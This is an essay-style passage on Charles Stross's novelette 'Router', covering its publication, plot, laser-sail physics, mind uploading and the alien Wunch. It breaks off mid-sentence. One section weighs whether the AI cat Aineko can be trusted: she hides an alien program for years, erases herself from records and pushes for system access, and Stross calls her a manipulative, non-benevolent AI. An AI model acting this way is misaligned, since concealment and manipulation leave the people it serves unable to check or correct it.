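# Charles Stross's "Router": uploaded minds meet an alien network

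## The story and where it came from

"Router" is a science fiction novelette by the British writer Charles Stross. It appeared in the American magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction* in September 2002. Its sixty-three characters have copied themselves into software and are flying in a ship the size of a drink can to an alien communications device about three light-years from Earth. The device passes data to others like it across the galaxy, much as an internet router passes data between computer networks. The crew hope to join this network, but the first aliens to answer them are swindlers.

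"Router" is the fifth of nine linked stories. *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) lists the magazine issues in which they appeared: "Lobsters" (June 2001), "Troubadour" (October/November 2001), "Tourist" (February 2002), "Halo" (June 2002), "Router" (September 2002), "Nightfall" (April 2003), "Curator" (December 2003), "Elector" (October/November 2004) and "Survivor" (December 2004). Ace Books published them as a single novel on July 5, 2005, with "Router" as chapter 5. The novel's title is the musical term for speeding up. Three stories follow Manfred Macx, who makes a career of giving ideas away, three follow his daughter Amber, and the last three mostly concern her son Sirhan.

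A fix-up is a novel assembled from published stories. Stross joked in Lebkowsky's *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003), a Q&A thread on the online forum the WELL, that Ace was so allergic to fix-ups that *Accelerando* was officially not one. He said in *Charles Stross* (2005), an interview with the science fiction news magazine Locus, that the magazine and book versions differed by about 10 percent. He had polished the text, cut repeated explanations and fixed a couple of serious contradictions in the plot.

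### Origin in the dot-com boom

Stross qualified as a pharmacist, disliked the work, and retrained in computer science. In the late 1990s he was the first programmer at Datacash, a start-up that handled card payments for online businesses. He joined two weeks before the company legally existed and left two months after its stock market flotation. Programmers there joked that five "web years" went by in every calendar year. In Nekoplz's *From Dungeons to Singularity*, an interview from shortly before the novel appeared, he explained that "Lobsters" began as an attempt to get that feeling onto paper. He said he meant the boom in web technology, not the speculators' bubble that followed.

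Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross's autobiography* (2009) quotes a memoir from Stross's blog, in which he describes spending most of two years under stress, with fiction as a "therapeutic distraction" at weekends. The worst part was a French bank's payment system, which could process a customer's card and then lose the acknowledgement whenever the line between London and Paris failed. The experience resembles the story's premise of connecting to a stranger's network by relying on the stranger's own documentation, though it may be too neat to see one behind the other. Some twenty years after the novel, Stross told AFP that he had been "trying to bottle up all the future shock I was living with".

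Stross, posting as cstross on Hacker News in May 2026, said he wrote "Lobsters" in 1998. In Lebkowsky's thread he said 1998 or early 1999. Both dates fall within the dot-com boom. He almost certainly wrote "Router" after the crash of early 2000, which eliminated the job he was about to start and pushed him into full-time writing. That year's events may have influenced his account of Amber's expedition, which spends money very quickly and is pursued across interstellar space by a lawyer.

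Stross thought the first story needed a sequel set five years later. Halfway through writing it, he told Locus, he had the "insane idea" of a trilogy of trilogies about three generations. The whole project took him five years. He took his method from Bruce Sterling's novel *Schismatrix*, which had packed enough invention for a long series of space adventures into one short book. Stross wanted to do the same with cyberpunk, the 1980s style of science fiction about people at the mercy of huge corporations.

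### What happened before the voyage

Su Ang, a crew member, explains much of the back story to a journalist in a bar. The first minds turned into software were those of spiny lobsters. They escaped from their laboratory onto the internet, and Manfred Macx negotiated their freedom in exchange for their help running an orbital factory for the investor Bob Franklin. The lobsters also wanted to emigrate, so their contract required Franklin to pay for a deep-space transmitter to beam them out among the stars.

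Something answered, and specialists spent a decade establishing that one message was a map with directions to the nearest router. They could not work out a second, more complex message. Only Manfred's robot cat, Aineko, recognised it as a reply to the lobsters, modelled on their nervous system. Aineko had been a factory-made toy some twenty-five years before the voyage, and upgrades had since made it an artificial intelligence with opinions and plans of its own. Stross (2003) told a reader in the WELL thread that the name, meaning "AI Cat", is a pun on Sony's robot dog Aibo.

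Amber Macx grew up tightly controlled by her mother, Pamela. In her early teens she escaped by making herself the legal slave of a shell company and joining a mining ship bound for Jupiter, where she declared a small asteroid her own sovereign state. By the time of "Router", the state, called the Ring Imperium, has eighteen thousand inhabitants, a revived form of medieval Scots law, and a bank of lasers strong enough to push a very small ship to another star.

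### The plot

In the version in Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), the story opens well into the voyage. The passengers of the *Field Circus* are uploads, software copies of people run from maps of their brains. They live in simulated bodies and rooms while most of the originals carry on with their lives at home. Amber is their queen. Her lover, Pierre Naqet, is avoiding her after a sexual experiment that left him ashamed. A lawyer, Alan Glashwiecz, arrives as data on the beam from Jupiter with a lawsuit on Pamela's behalf that could cost Amber everything she owns. Amber's laws prescribe trial by combat. She names Pierre her champion and turns the combat into a contest over who can trade better with the aliens.

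The ship reaches the brown dwarf Hyundai +4904/-56. Aineko signals the router in orbit there, and a trade delegation uploads itself aboard suspiciously fast. The visitors call themselves the Wunch and wear the bodies of giant lobsters. Boris, a gloomy crewman, and Sadeq, the ship's Muslim theologian, think they are scavengers using other people's tools, and messages from elsewhere on the network confirm their bad reputation. Glashwiecz tries to make a private deal, but one of the lobsters devours him and hatches into a clawed likeness of Pamela. Pierre and Boris copy themselves and kill the intruders with swords, while Su Ang cuts the incoming link.

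Amber proposes to send a copy of herself through the router, and each passenger decides whether to join her. Boris asks why no alien has ever visited Earth if the network is so easy to cross, and he stays behind with Su Ang. Pierre, Sadeq and the cat go. Amber sets a timer to restart the travelers in a billion seconds, about thirty-two years, if nobody has returned by then. The story ends as their data arrives two hundred light-years away, and "Nightfall" tells what they find.

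A brown dwarf is a body heavier than a planet but too light to burn as a star. Hyundai, the brown dwarf in the story, gives off no visible light, so Stross can place it nearer to the Sun than Proxima Centauri and have it go unnoticed until an infrared survey early in the century. He gives it eight times the mass of Jupiter. Astronomers often set the minimum for a brown dwarf at about thirteen Jupiter masses, where heavy hydrogen begins to fuse, and by that rule Hyundai would be a stray planet.

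### News from home

Four bulletins from the solar system interrupt the story of the voyage. In the first, cheap cures for ageing have ruined the insurance industry, and India and Pakistan have fought a nuclear war in which satellites stopped most of the missiles. By the third, machines have taken Mercury apart and a cloud of processors has almost hidden the Sun. In the last, the roughly two billion mostly unmodified humans left on Earth wonder why the civilization they resented has gone quiet.

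The bulletins also contain a clock, which measures the solar system's computing power against its mass in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Stross said in Lebkowsky's thread that he stole it from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The figures are consistent with one another. The first bulletin gives about a thousand MIPS per gram, and the planets together weigh roughly 2.7 × 10³⁰ grams, so the total should be a little over 10³³ MIPS, which matches the second bulletin. The fourth gives 10⁴², a billion times as much, which Stross describes as enough for a billion civilizations like the one before the planets came apart.

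Hardly any of this news reaches the crew. Stross calls their ship a "hick backwater" and a "fossil", and its isolation is useful to him. He told Nekoplz that the singularity had scared writers because it destroys ordinary plots, since human thoughts come to matter as little to events as barking dogs do to air traffic control. Aboard the *Field Circus*, people still think at human speed, quarrel, fall in love and make decisions with consequences. The blogger lethargic_man, who belonged to Stross's writers' group in Edinburgh, noted in 2005 that the novel stays inside the singularity for longer than anything else he had read, then deliberately moves its viewpoint to the sidelines. Much of that move takes place in "Router".

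### When was the singularity?

The singularity, in the sense the novelist Vernor Vinge brought into science fiction, is a supposed point at which technological change becomes too fast for earlier minds to predict. Five hours before arrival, in a simulated Amsterdam café, the journalist Donna asks the crew whether they believe in the singularity and, if so, where it is.

Pierre compares the singularity to the American Christian belief that the faithful will fly up to heaven, and drinks to "the rapture of the nerds". (The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) credits the phrase to Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*. Stross thanks MacLeod for reading early drafts of *Accelerando*, so the toast is probably to a friend.) Pierre still dates the singularity to four years ago, when the crew first ran as software aboard the ship. Su Ang prefers the 2010s, when Manfred freed the lobsters.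 Boris says it has not happened yet, because a singularity requires an infinite rate of change. Pierre then proposes June 6, 1969, as the day the first packets passed between two IMPs, the machines that served as routers on the network that grew into the internet. (The first message between two IMPs actually went out on October 29 of that year.) He argues that nobody before then could have predicted the world since. Boris loses patience and calls the whole idea "Christian mystic rapture recycled for atheist nerds".

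They disagree because they apply different tests. If the only test is whether earlier people could have foreseen what came next, 1969 qualifies, but so do many other developments. lethargic_man, who quotes the scene at length, makes a case for the invention of writing around 3100 BCE, and another for farming. A reader of his blog objected that unpredictability is necessary but not sufficient, and that there must also be a sustained and increasing rate of change that people without augmentation cannot keep up with. Another reader asked whether a stick and a clay tablet count as augmentation, and got no firm answer. Boris's test is much stricter. Exponential growth fails it because an exponential curve has a finite value and slope at every moment. Only something like 1/(T − t), which goes to infinity at a fixed date T, would satisfy him, and it is hard to see what physical process could follow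 such a curve to the end.

Su Ang answers Boris without discussing the dates. She points out that sixty-odd people have moved out of their own heads while awake and are about to connect themselves to a machine that ancient aliens built, and asks how he can call a fundamental change in the human condition nonsense. Boris concedes that uploading is not nonsense, but maintains that the singularity is. His position seems sensible, and Amber later takes a similar view, dismissing events at home as "just a brief burst of acceleration". Stross's own bulletins tend to support her, since they describe a "downslope" after "the moment of maximum change", meaning that the rate of change peaks and then falls. In interviews he was less strict about the term, and told Nekoplz that the novel takes its characters through a "hard take-off singularity".

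### Reception

"Router" was shortlisted for the British Science Fiction Association (BSFA) award for best short fiction of 2002 but lost to Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Other stories in the series did better. Locus' *Charles Stross* (2011) records nominations for "Lobsters" (Hugo and Nebula), "Halo" (Hugo and Sturgeon) and "Nightfall" (Hugo and BSFA). The novel *Accelerando* won the 2006 Locus Award for best science fiction novel and was a finalist for the Hugo and the Arthur C. Clarke Award.

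Reviewers tended to agree that the novel is full of ideas but differed over whether it is a novel. lethargic_man, a friend, found the density of ideas astounding and thought it made other writers' futures look staid. Bayesian Investor's *Accelerando!* (2005) called the book an "entertaining collection of loosely related anecdotes" and suspected Stross of showing off his geeky knowledge. The Stone City's *Accelerando* (2005) advised readers to remember that the chapters began as independent novelettes. "Router" partly fits that description. Su Ang's lecture on the lobsters informs magazine readers who missed the earlier issues, but repeats what readers of the novel already know. Yet the story hardly stands alone, since it ends with its main characters in transit.

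Complaints about the middle of the book apply more directly to "Router". HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (42)*, a short notice from 2022, describes the first three stories as knotty and heavy with jargon, and says Amber's voyage then takes the book off on a tangent. That description is fair, because the upheaval that gives the novel its title happens at home, and "Router" sends Amber away from it. The American Interest nonetheless called *Accelerando* "the quintessential novel of the Singularity genre", and the book has kept a following among people who think about artificial intelligence professionally or as a hobby. *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, says that people debating a gradual rise of AI mostly picture the early stretch that humans can still follow, and uses the novel to fill the gap.

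## The ship and the uploaded people aboard it

Lasers in orbit around Jupiter push the *Field Circus* to the brown dwarf, just under three light-years away, in a little less than seven years. The ship has no engine or fuel, its computer weighs one kilogram, and its sail weighs a hundred. In *Accelerando*, Stross explains that the ship is tiny because a probe large enough for one human body would need more energy than even the "vast energy budget" of the new states around Jupiter allows.

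Stross calls the ship a starwisp, a very light interstellar probe propelled by a beam from home. The word and most of the engineering come from two papers by Robert Forward, a physicist at Hughes Research Laboratories in California. In the first, from 1984, Forward worked out how a laser could push a reflecting sail to another star. According to Parkin (2018), the systems director of the laser-sail project Breakthrough Starshot, Forward suggested combining many lasers into a phased array that acts as one enormous laser. A 65-gigawatt laser would accelerate his simplest probe, which weighed a ton and had a 3.6-kilometer sail, to 11 percent of the speed of light in three years.

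The second paper, from 1985, described Starwisp. Centauri Dreams' *The Case for Beamed Sails* (2011) describes it as a wire mesh about a kilometer across, weighing sixteen grams, with a microchip at every crossing and pushed by a 10-gigawatt microwave beam. Stross's ship is sixty times heavier even without its sail, and light pushes it, so it draws more on the 1984 paper. But Stross adapts the mesh's chips into tiny computers with light receptors, which cover the back of the ship's sail and turn it into an eye more than a hundred meters wide. Boris uses it to look for the router.

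A laser at home can push a ship away but cannot pull it to a stop. Forward solved this with a two-part sail. For a trip to Alpha Centauri, LunarSail's *Using Laser-Pushed Lightsails For Interstellar Travel* describes a 71-ton inner sail, which carries the payload, inside a 710-ton ring. Near the star, the ring detaches and flies ahead, and its curved surface reflects the laser light back onto the front of the inner sail, slowing it down. Stross's ship likewise sheds its primary sail, which drifts on into space and reflects light back onto the remaining sail.

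### Speed, power and aim

In the opening scene the ship's momentum has passed half its rest mass, and Stross correctly says that a kilogram now has the kinetic energy of a "multimegaton hydrogen bomb". Momentum of half the rest mass means p = 0.5mc, where m is the mass and c the speed of light. Relativistic momentum is γmv, where v is the speed and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) is the factor by which a moving clock slows, so the ship's speed is 0.447c and γ is 1.118. Its kinetic energy, (γ − 1)mc², is 1.06 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram, or about 2.5 megatons of TNT.

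Amber has 200 gigawatts of lasers. *Advanced Solar- and Laser-pushed Lightsail Concepts* (Landis, 1999) gives the thrust from reflected light as 6.7 newtons per gigawatt, or 2P/c for a beam of power P. If every laser fires at the sail, the thrust is about 1,330 newtons and the 101-kilogram ship accelerates at 1.35 g. At that rate it would reach 0.447c in under four months, but the receding sail redshifts the light, which by the end pushes with only 38 percent of its original force. Allowing for this loss, the time is (mc²/4P)[(D³ − 1)/3 + D − 1], where D is the final Doppler factor, 1.618. That gives 223 days, or just over seven months, and leaves the ship 0.17 light-years out. If braking takes about as long, the three-light-year trip takes slightly more than seven years, so Stross's speed, power and travel time agree well.

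Aineko tells Pierre that braking will begin in two million seconds by the ship's time and five or six million by time at home, but at 0.447c the second figure should be 2.2 million. Her figures imply a γ of 2.5 to 3, which requires a speed above 0.9c, and a ship that fast would arrive in little more than three years. If the simulation were running slowly, that could explain the discrepancy, but Stross says it runs at "merely normal speed".

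The power supply has a stranger fault. Superconducting tethers hang from Amalthea, a small inner moon, and generate electricity by dragging through Jupiter's magnetic field. In the story, this energy comes from the moon's orbital momentum, and Amber has to fend off protests about de-orbiting it. Jupiter and its field turn once in about ten hours, while Amalthea takes about twelve to complete an orbit, so the field would overtake the moon and push it outward, and the power would come from Jupiter's rotation. A later bulletin instead describes a loop of cable skimming the cloud tops. The loop would work as Stross says, because anything orbiting that low moves faster than the field.

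The main difficulty is keeping the light on the sail, because even a perfect laser beam spreads out. Landis gives the minimum width of the focused spot as 2.44λs/a, where λ is the wavelength, s is the distance and a is the width of the lens. Forward's design is consistent with this limit, since his 1,000-kilometer lens would focus infrared light to a spot about 3.9 kilometers wide at 0.17 light-years, close to the width of his sail. For a sail 100 meters wide and blue-green light of 500 nanometers, the lens would have to be 19,000 kilometers wide by the end of the boost, about one and a half times as wide as the Earth. Braking takes place near the brown dwarf and would need a lens about 350,000 kilometers wide. With only Forward's lens, about six megawatts of the 200 gigawatts would reach the sail at that distance, and stopping could take thousands of years.

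Stross mentions no lens, only a "fly's eye grid of lasers". The diameter of Amalthea's orbit happens to be about 350,000 kilometers, so a phased array strung around that orbit would be wide enough. But it would be almost entirely empty space, and an array that fills a thousandth of its area puts only about a thousandth of its light into the central spot. The operators would also have to aim at where the ship will be three years later. Amber worries about the beam because it has failed six times on the voyage, for seconds or minutes, and she suspects power cuts at home. She decides not to rely on it to brake all the way to the router, and instead takes a slower route that uses the gravity of Hyundai and its moons.

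A wider sail would need a smaller braking lens and run cooler. A hundred kilograms of aluminum at Forward's chosen thickness of 20 nanometers would make a disk 1.5 kilometers across, reducing the lens to about 23,000 kilometers. On a 100-meter sail, the full beam delivers 25 megawatts per square meter, some 2,500 times the limit Parkin gives for Forward's metal sails. The wider sail would still receive about ten times that limit. Landis proposed replacing the metal with thin films of heat-resistant materials that absorb very little light, such as zirconium dioxide. Stross's "more than a hundred meters" allows for a bigger sail, though part of the mass is spare flakes for repairs.

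The crew need the flakes because dust keeps wearing the sail away. Stross gives each grain the energy of an artillery shell, but a grain would have to be about a tenth of a millimeter across to carry that much. A typical interstellar grain is a thousand times narrower, so it has a billionth of the mass and would strike with about 0.02 joules.

### Living as software

To make an upload, someone first has to map a brain. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two routes, either replacing the brain part by part or scanning it and loading the result into a computer. The crew must have been scanned, since most of their original bodies are still walking around at home. Su Ang's account sounds more like gradual replacement, though, because she says that nanotechnology and "electron spin resonance mapping" migrated the crew out of their heads while they were awake.

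The ship's computer then runs the map. It sends the simulated brain the signals that eyes, skin and gut would send, reads the brain's commands to its muscles, and passes them to a simulated body in a simulated world. A physics model sets the rules of that world. In the bar, it prevents Pierre from breaking the glass he is gripping. When Boris drinks a cocktail of live box jellyfish there, the stings hurt, but the injury is limited to a mild burn. The rules differ in other rooms. The bridge is an ocean liner from a famous film, and the throne room is the Paris of 1572, where Amber insists on realism, so Pierre's codpiece chafes.

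Time is adjustable too. During the approach to Hyundai, the bridge runs at a tenth of normal speed to shorten the wait for the crew. Pierre stops a court ceremony to talk privately with Su Ang and restarts it afterwards. The crew use ghosts, temporary copies of themselves, for errands. Pierre sends a couple to meet the new arrivals while he mends the sail, and when the first one merges back into him, he suddenly remembers meeting the lawyer. Amber sends copies through *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and its film versions, then shivers as she takes in their memories.

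Rank aboard the ship depends largely on computer permissions. Only Amber can pull Pierre out of the bar and into her chamber without asking, and Glashwiecz becomes dangerous because he has bullied access rights out of Amber's mother. Permissions also apply to mental states and sensations. Boris runs a background process that stops him getting too drunk where it might hurt his reputation, and Pierre calls stress "something I can turn off". The experiment that estranged Pierre from Amber fed her body's sensations to his senses.

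The crew keep simulated bodies, though they have enough control to do without them. They have dropped what they dislike, such as cramp and vomiting, but they still breathe, because suppressing the reflex is disturbing unless they also edit the part of the brain that controls it. They eat for pleasure and can easily get dishes such as sautéed dodo. Pierre finds living this way a little shameful. He tells Su Ang that they are "pigs in cyberspace", wallowing in fleshy simulations and unable to experience their new environment directly.

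The phrase is the title of an essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) argued that a human mind does badly without senses, since people begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank. Uploads would therefore need simulated bodies, which would put them at a serious disadvantage against programs that had none. Moravec compared such a person to a diver in heavy gear trying to keep up with "acrobatic dolphins". Uploads who wanted to compete would simplify the body, then replace parts of the mind, until nothing human was left. The crew of the *Field Circus* have so far escaped that pressure because they are alone on their ship and nobody there charges them for computing time.

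Moravec's figures can also be used to check whether sixty-three people fit into a drink can. He put a brain at under 10¹⁵ bits and allowed a thousand times as much for the body and its surroundings, so the crew need about 6 × 10¹⁹ bits. A kilogram of carbon has enough atoms to store this, with 5 × 10²⁵ in total, or some 800,000 per bit. Running the minds is harder because computing produces heat. Stross's second bulletin equates 10³³ MIPS with a million billion human minds, or 10¹⁸ MIPS each. Erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each instruction erased one bit, the crew would give off 180 kilowatts, and the can would have to glow hotter than a lamp filament to get rid of the heat. A computer that hardly ever erased anything could avoid this. The heat could also be much lower if a brain needs less computing power than Stross's figure, and elsewhere Moravec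 guessed 10⁸ MIPS, ten billion times less.

Most of the figures in Amber's court are zimboes, who claim to be conscious but are not. A comment under Stross's *Three Arguments Against the Singularity* (2011), unsigned but apparently his, credits the word to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett's zimbo is a zombie that monitors its own states and so sincerely reports having an inner life, and he used it to argue that there is no difference between such a creature and us. Stross assumes there is a difference, and his zimboes also intend to deceive. He gives no test for telling a zimboe from a conscious being. Amber thought Aineko was a zimboe until a couple of years before the story, and Stross does not say what changed her mind. Nobody aboard asks whether the soldiers and ladies-in-waiting are conscious.

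### Who is a copy?

Donna the journalist runs eight instances of herself at once. When Pierre warns her about the ship's privacy code, she protests that trapping a copy of someone to record its responses "would be assault under Ring legal code". The word "assault" suggests that the rule protects the copy, as a person with its own right not to be locked up from the moment it starts to run, rather than the original's secrets.

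The lawyer Glashwiecz has suffered under the same arrangement. He was in a Paris apartment, losing to Manfred, and then suddenly it was seventeen years later and he was standing in front of his older self, who offered him a junior partnership in a firm called Glashwiecz and Selves. Six other copies of him were doing research in the outer office. He finds it humiliating and volunteered for the voyage to get away. His complaint depends on the idea that he is a different person from his employer, with his own interests and a bad contract.

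Then Glashwiecz mentions that another of his copies contested the terms, and that he left her in his apartment freezer. "It's not murder - I'm still here, right?" he says. His defense relies on the pattern view, on which a person is the pattern that all the copies share and survives as long as any copy does. But his grievance against his older self assumes that they are separate people. If they are the same person, his older self never exploited anyone.

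The lawsuit against Amber raises a legal version of the puzzle. The plaintiffs have subpoenaed the original Amber at Jupiter, the lawyer serves papers on the copy, and if he wins he takes everything. The courts evidently treat the two Ambers as one owner, although Ring law protects each copy from assault separately. These rules are compatible, since business partners are separate people and can still be liable for each other's debts. But nobody asks which Amber would control the fortune if they disagreed.

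Pierre's case is harder. When the aliens attack, he realizes that "this instance of me could die forever". Another Pierre is alive at home, but this does not comfort him, so he is not relying on the pattern view. Minutes later he multiplies himself to fight, sacrifices the copies freely, and ends up as one man again. A filter keeps most of the killing out of his long-term memory, and he recalls the rest in the third person before forgetting it forever.

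John Locke held in the seventeenth century that a person extends as far back as his consciousness of past actions. By that test, the Pierre who walks away did not do the killing. Locke thought courts were right to punish a drunk who could not remember his crime, because they could not tell real forgetting from pretense. On the *Field Circus* a court could tell, since the software would show what Pierre had lost. But Pierre had deliberately turned up a damper on his feelings before he started, and a rule that excused him would let anyone arrange his own innocence in advance. He cannot remain entirely innocent anyway, because the crew later review recordings of the fight.

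An article in The New Atlantis raises the more basic objection that Moravec's talk of moving a mind to a machine treats "me" as something separate from brain and body, which is in effect a soul. Su Ang's word "migrated" is open to the same objection, since her original, if still living at home, has not migrated anywhere. The objection matters less for the ship, which needs only working copies, whether or not anyone has traveled.

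### Stross's second thoughts

Around 1991, Stross joined a mailing list for extropians, optimists about improving human beings through technology, and picked up many of these ideas there. He said so in a discussion on the WELL, Newcomb's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), where he also called *Accelerando* a "non-cynical look at a singularity". By then readers had been writing to him as though he shared the characters' beliefs. He had summarized his position as "Santa Claus doesn't exist" when he replied to them in *Three Arguments Against the Singularity*.

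He was milder about uploading, which he thought "not obviously impossible", though he doubted that people could do much with it. He argued that evolution shaped human minds for bodies in a living world, and that the hardest part of uploading would probably be "the body and its interactions with its surroundings". He quoted Moravec's passage about a diver among dolphins at length. He also predicted a holy war, because a mind running on a computer would refute the idea of an immortal soul. Nine years earlier, he had given Pierre the same doubt about minds and bodies. The prediction of a holy war fits awkwardly with Sadeq, who becomes an upload, remains a devout Muslim, and hopes to preach to aliens. A religious reader who commented on the essay in effect sided with Sadeq, and pointed out that Christians had long discussed intelligent beings without souls.

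The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*, called the essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He agreed that unmodified uploads would lose out in the long run, but he cared about whether uploads would arrive before powerful hand-written AI and, if they did, how long nearly unmodified ones would dominate. Stross's essay barely addresses either question, though it does give a reason not to plan one's life around uploading, which seems to be what he wanted from it. Later in the same 2012 discussion, Stross said that uploading everyone tomorrow would be "kind of cool" and described himself as "a skeptic, not a hater".

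Brain mapping has since advanced, though on a small scale. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map in *Nature* of about a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, along with recordings of some 75,000 neurons. A human brain is over a million times larger. The team had to cut the tissue into thousands of slices, so a passenger mapped this way would leave no living original behind. A wiring map may not be enough, either. The stomatogastric ganglion, the nerve cluster on which Aineko modeled her lobster emulator, has only about thirty neurons. The neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder argued in 2013 that a wiring diagram is not enough to determine what even this circuit will do, because chemical signals keep changing how its neurons respond.

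## The alien message, the Wunch and the attack

Aineko built her lobster emulator to run the second alien message, which human specialists had failed to read. The specialists first looked for prime numbers, which was sensible because humans have used primes in their own messages. The message that astronomers beamed from Arecibo, Puerto Rico, in 1974 has 1,679 bits. That number is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, so a recipient might guess that the bits form a picture 23 squares wide and 73 high. When the specialists found no primes, they assumed that the message was a program for an unknown computer. They tried to breed a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, that could run it without halting immediately.

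Aineko assumed the message was a reply to the lobsters, because the only parts of a mind that anyone on Earth had beamed into deep space were theirs. She read it as the plan of a neural network made of lobster neurons. She ran it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other programs and systems, and got it working on the 741st attempt. It began talking to her about five weeks after she picked it up. It turned out to be a protocol stack, the layered software that lets a machine join a network. The senders had attached a lobster's neural network so that it could learn to translate for humans.

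A lobster's nerve cluster is tiny, but senders who know how a few kinds of neuron behave can design a much larger network from them, as an engineer can design a computer from a few kinds of component. It is harder to believe that none of the specialists considered that the message might be a reply to the lobsters, whose departure through a deep-space tracking network can hardly have gone unnoticed. Still, a real exercise gives Stross some support. The astronomer Michael Garrett's *Beyond the Beacon* (2026) describes A Sign in Space, a project that released a simulated alien message for the public to decode. Thousands of people took part and extracted the signal within days, but they needed another year to recognize that it contained a picture of amino acids.

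### Can Amber trust the cat?

When Amber questions her, Aineko has been carrying the program for 216,429,052 seconds, which she calls just under six years, though it is nearly seven. She told nobody because Manfred had treated her like a house pet and because she enjoyed watching the experts fail. Pamela had also tampered with her so that she would copy herself through Manfred's corporate network and subvert the people and programs that trusted him. Aineko declined because Pamela had annoyed her too, saying, "I don't like people who try to use me."

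This is only slightly reassuring, because a cat who refuses to work for Pamela is probably not Pamela's spy but could drop Amber for the same reason. The cat holds no shares in the expedition. In the bar she sits at the lawyer's table, then edits herself out of the room's history, so Amber could not check up on her in the records.

Aineko insists that the program is safe and has no buried time bombs, and says she has had plenty of time to look. But years without trouble are weak evidence, because a translator biased toward its makers can do little harm until they arrive to bargain. Amber also has only the cat's account of what happened in the sandbox, and Aineko would presumably give the same assurance if the program had corrupted her.

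Amber uses Aineko, the cat, without giving way to her. Amber refuses to load the program into her own mind, though Aineko suggests it three times, and asks to talk to the program through the cat's language model instead. When the aliens arrive, Aineko offers to give them an interface to the ship's systems, but Amber stops her.

In a comment under *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, Stross described the cat as a superhuman AI who looks like a pet because that makes people easier to manipulate, and added, "Aineko is not benevolent." He was discussing the whole novel, including an ending in which she runs simulated people for her own purposes. The evidence up to "Nightfall" is more favorable to her. In that story, captors alter Amber's mind until she can neither see nor remember the cat, and Aineko undoes the damage. To escape, Aineko has to let Amber carry her as compressed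 data and rely on Amber to revive her. Amber still considers Aineko no more predictable than a real cat. Her best reason for trusting Aineko seems to be that they are stuck in the same small ship and need each other to get home.

### The first audience

The cat Aineko signals the router by bouncing a small laser off part of the sail, which takes the ship's computer to almost 80 percent of its capacity. Within minutes a trade delegation is uploading itself aboard, and Amber orders Aineko to keep the visitors inside the simulated Louvre and its grounds. They may speak to the crew only through a translator that the crew control. The court's sixteenth-century costume is also partly a precaution. Pierre explains to Su Ang that the visitors will learn little from seeing a Renaissance court, because so many different technological societies could have grown out of one.

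The visitors come in lobster bodies, but nobody aboard asks what became of the real lobsters who emigrated twenty years earlier. The leader complains that the room has no water in it and introduces the group as the Wunch. The name probably comes from the British spoonerism "a wunch of bankers." The leader dates the lobsters' broadcast to "forty thousand trillion light-kilometers ago," which Pierre takes to mean twenty years. If a light-kilometer is the time light takes to travel a kilometer, this is about 4,200 years, so the translator is already making errors that anyone could check.

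Amber says that her people want to join the network and trade with many species. The lobster, alarmed, tells her she cannot. It explains that the network is for a kind of being that the translator can render only as an "untranslatable entity signifier," and that neither humans nor the Wunch qualify. The Wunch are to "untranslatable concept #1" as a single-celled organism is to the Wunch, and anyone who tries to trade with the beings on the network invites death or a transition to concept #1.

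Amber stops time to consult her advisers. Aineko finds elements of "god" in concept #1, but thinks it means an upload that runs much faster than real time, like some of the minds back home. Aineko concludes that the Wunch want the crew to see them as gods. The conclusion is strange, because the lobster has just compared its own people to microbes. Amber accepts it anyway and decides that the Wunch are small-town hustlers exaggerating their importance to cheat newcomers. Sadeq, her theologian, later assures her that the visitors are not gods, although they never claimed to be. Amber's suspicion would make more sense if the Wunch were posing as middlemen who know how to deal with the gods and will do it for a price.

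Their offer fits that role. It includes the "sense of identity of a thousand civilizations," safe routes to a hundred archives, ways to control the risks of communication, a technique for manipulating matter at the molecular level, and a computing method based on quantum entanglement. Pierre dismisses all this as old-fashioned nanotechnology and shiny beads. He is right about the last two items, since engineers at home already have nanotechnology and have built entanglement circuits that can tell whether a calculation will ever finish. But the crew have no safe routes and no way to control the risks, and nobody asks about either.

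### The case against the Wunch

Boris has the most developed theory. He asks Amber to imagine that the people at home who reject uploading wake one morning to find everyone else gone and the planet's gadgets lying about. Some would smash what they found, while others would use it without much thought. He believes the Wunch are like the second group, scavengers who visit aliens to take their ideas and never improve themselves. They play a negative-sum game, in which the losers lose more than the winners gain.

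Amber adds that the visitors turned up too soon after the first signal and were probably waiting near the router for newcomers. Sadeq doubts that they understand how they made their contaminated grammar. He says they see it only as a tool that makes simple-minded aliens easier to negotiate with, and that they may have got it from somebody else. He also warns that the visitors may get scared and attack if the crew start editing their surroundings.

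Confirmation comes when Pierre advertises a market over the router and someone about two hundred light-years away answers that they want to talk. A second message translates only after Pierre corrects for interference in the lobster network. It is about the Wunch, who have a very bad reputation. Su Ang realizes that the grammar is deliberately corrupt and had blocked a message that would have damaged its suppliers' business.

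Aineko had tested the program by checking that it ran and talked, which a biased translator can easily do. It took a message from a third party to expose the bias. Garrett worries that real decoding could fail in a similar way. An AI trained only on human language, mathematics and images might impose familiar meanings on an alien signal and produce a fluent, coherent reading that is wrong. That bias would come from humans, whereas the Wunch's translator arrived with its bias built in. In both cases, fluency is weak evidence that a translation is accurate.

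### How the breach happened

Amber makes her most consequential mistake at the end of the first audience, when she recommends Glashwiecz to the Wunch as an independent trader. She does this because her trading contest with him requires both sides to have a chance, but it puts her prisoners in touch with a man who wants to take everything she owns.

The crew have several chances to stop the lawyer, Glashwiecz. Sadeq had offered to deal with him during the first contact, but Stross never shows him doing it. When Amber hears that Glashwiecz is planning a deal, she merely tells Pierre to ignore the Wunch and trade with others. Donna knows the most, because Glashwiecz drunkenly tells her that Pamela has given him the cat's access keys and that he will use them to get the translator and talk to the aliens directly. Donna apparently tells no one. A thousand seconds later (about seventeen minutes),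 Glashwiecz has deleted his hangover and is in the garden with the leading lobster.

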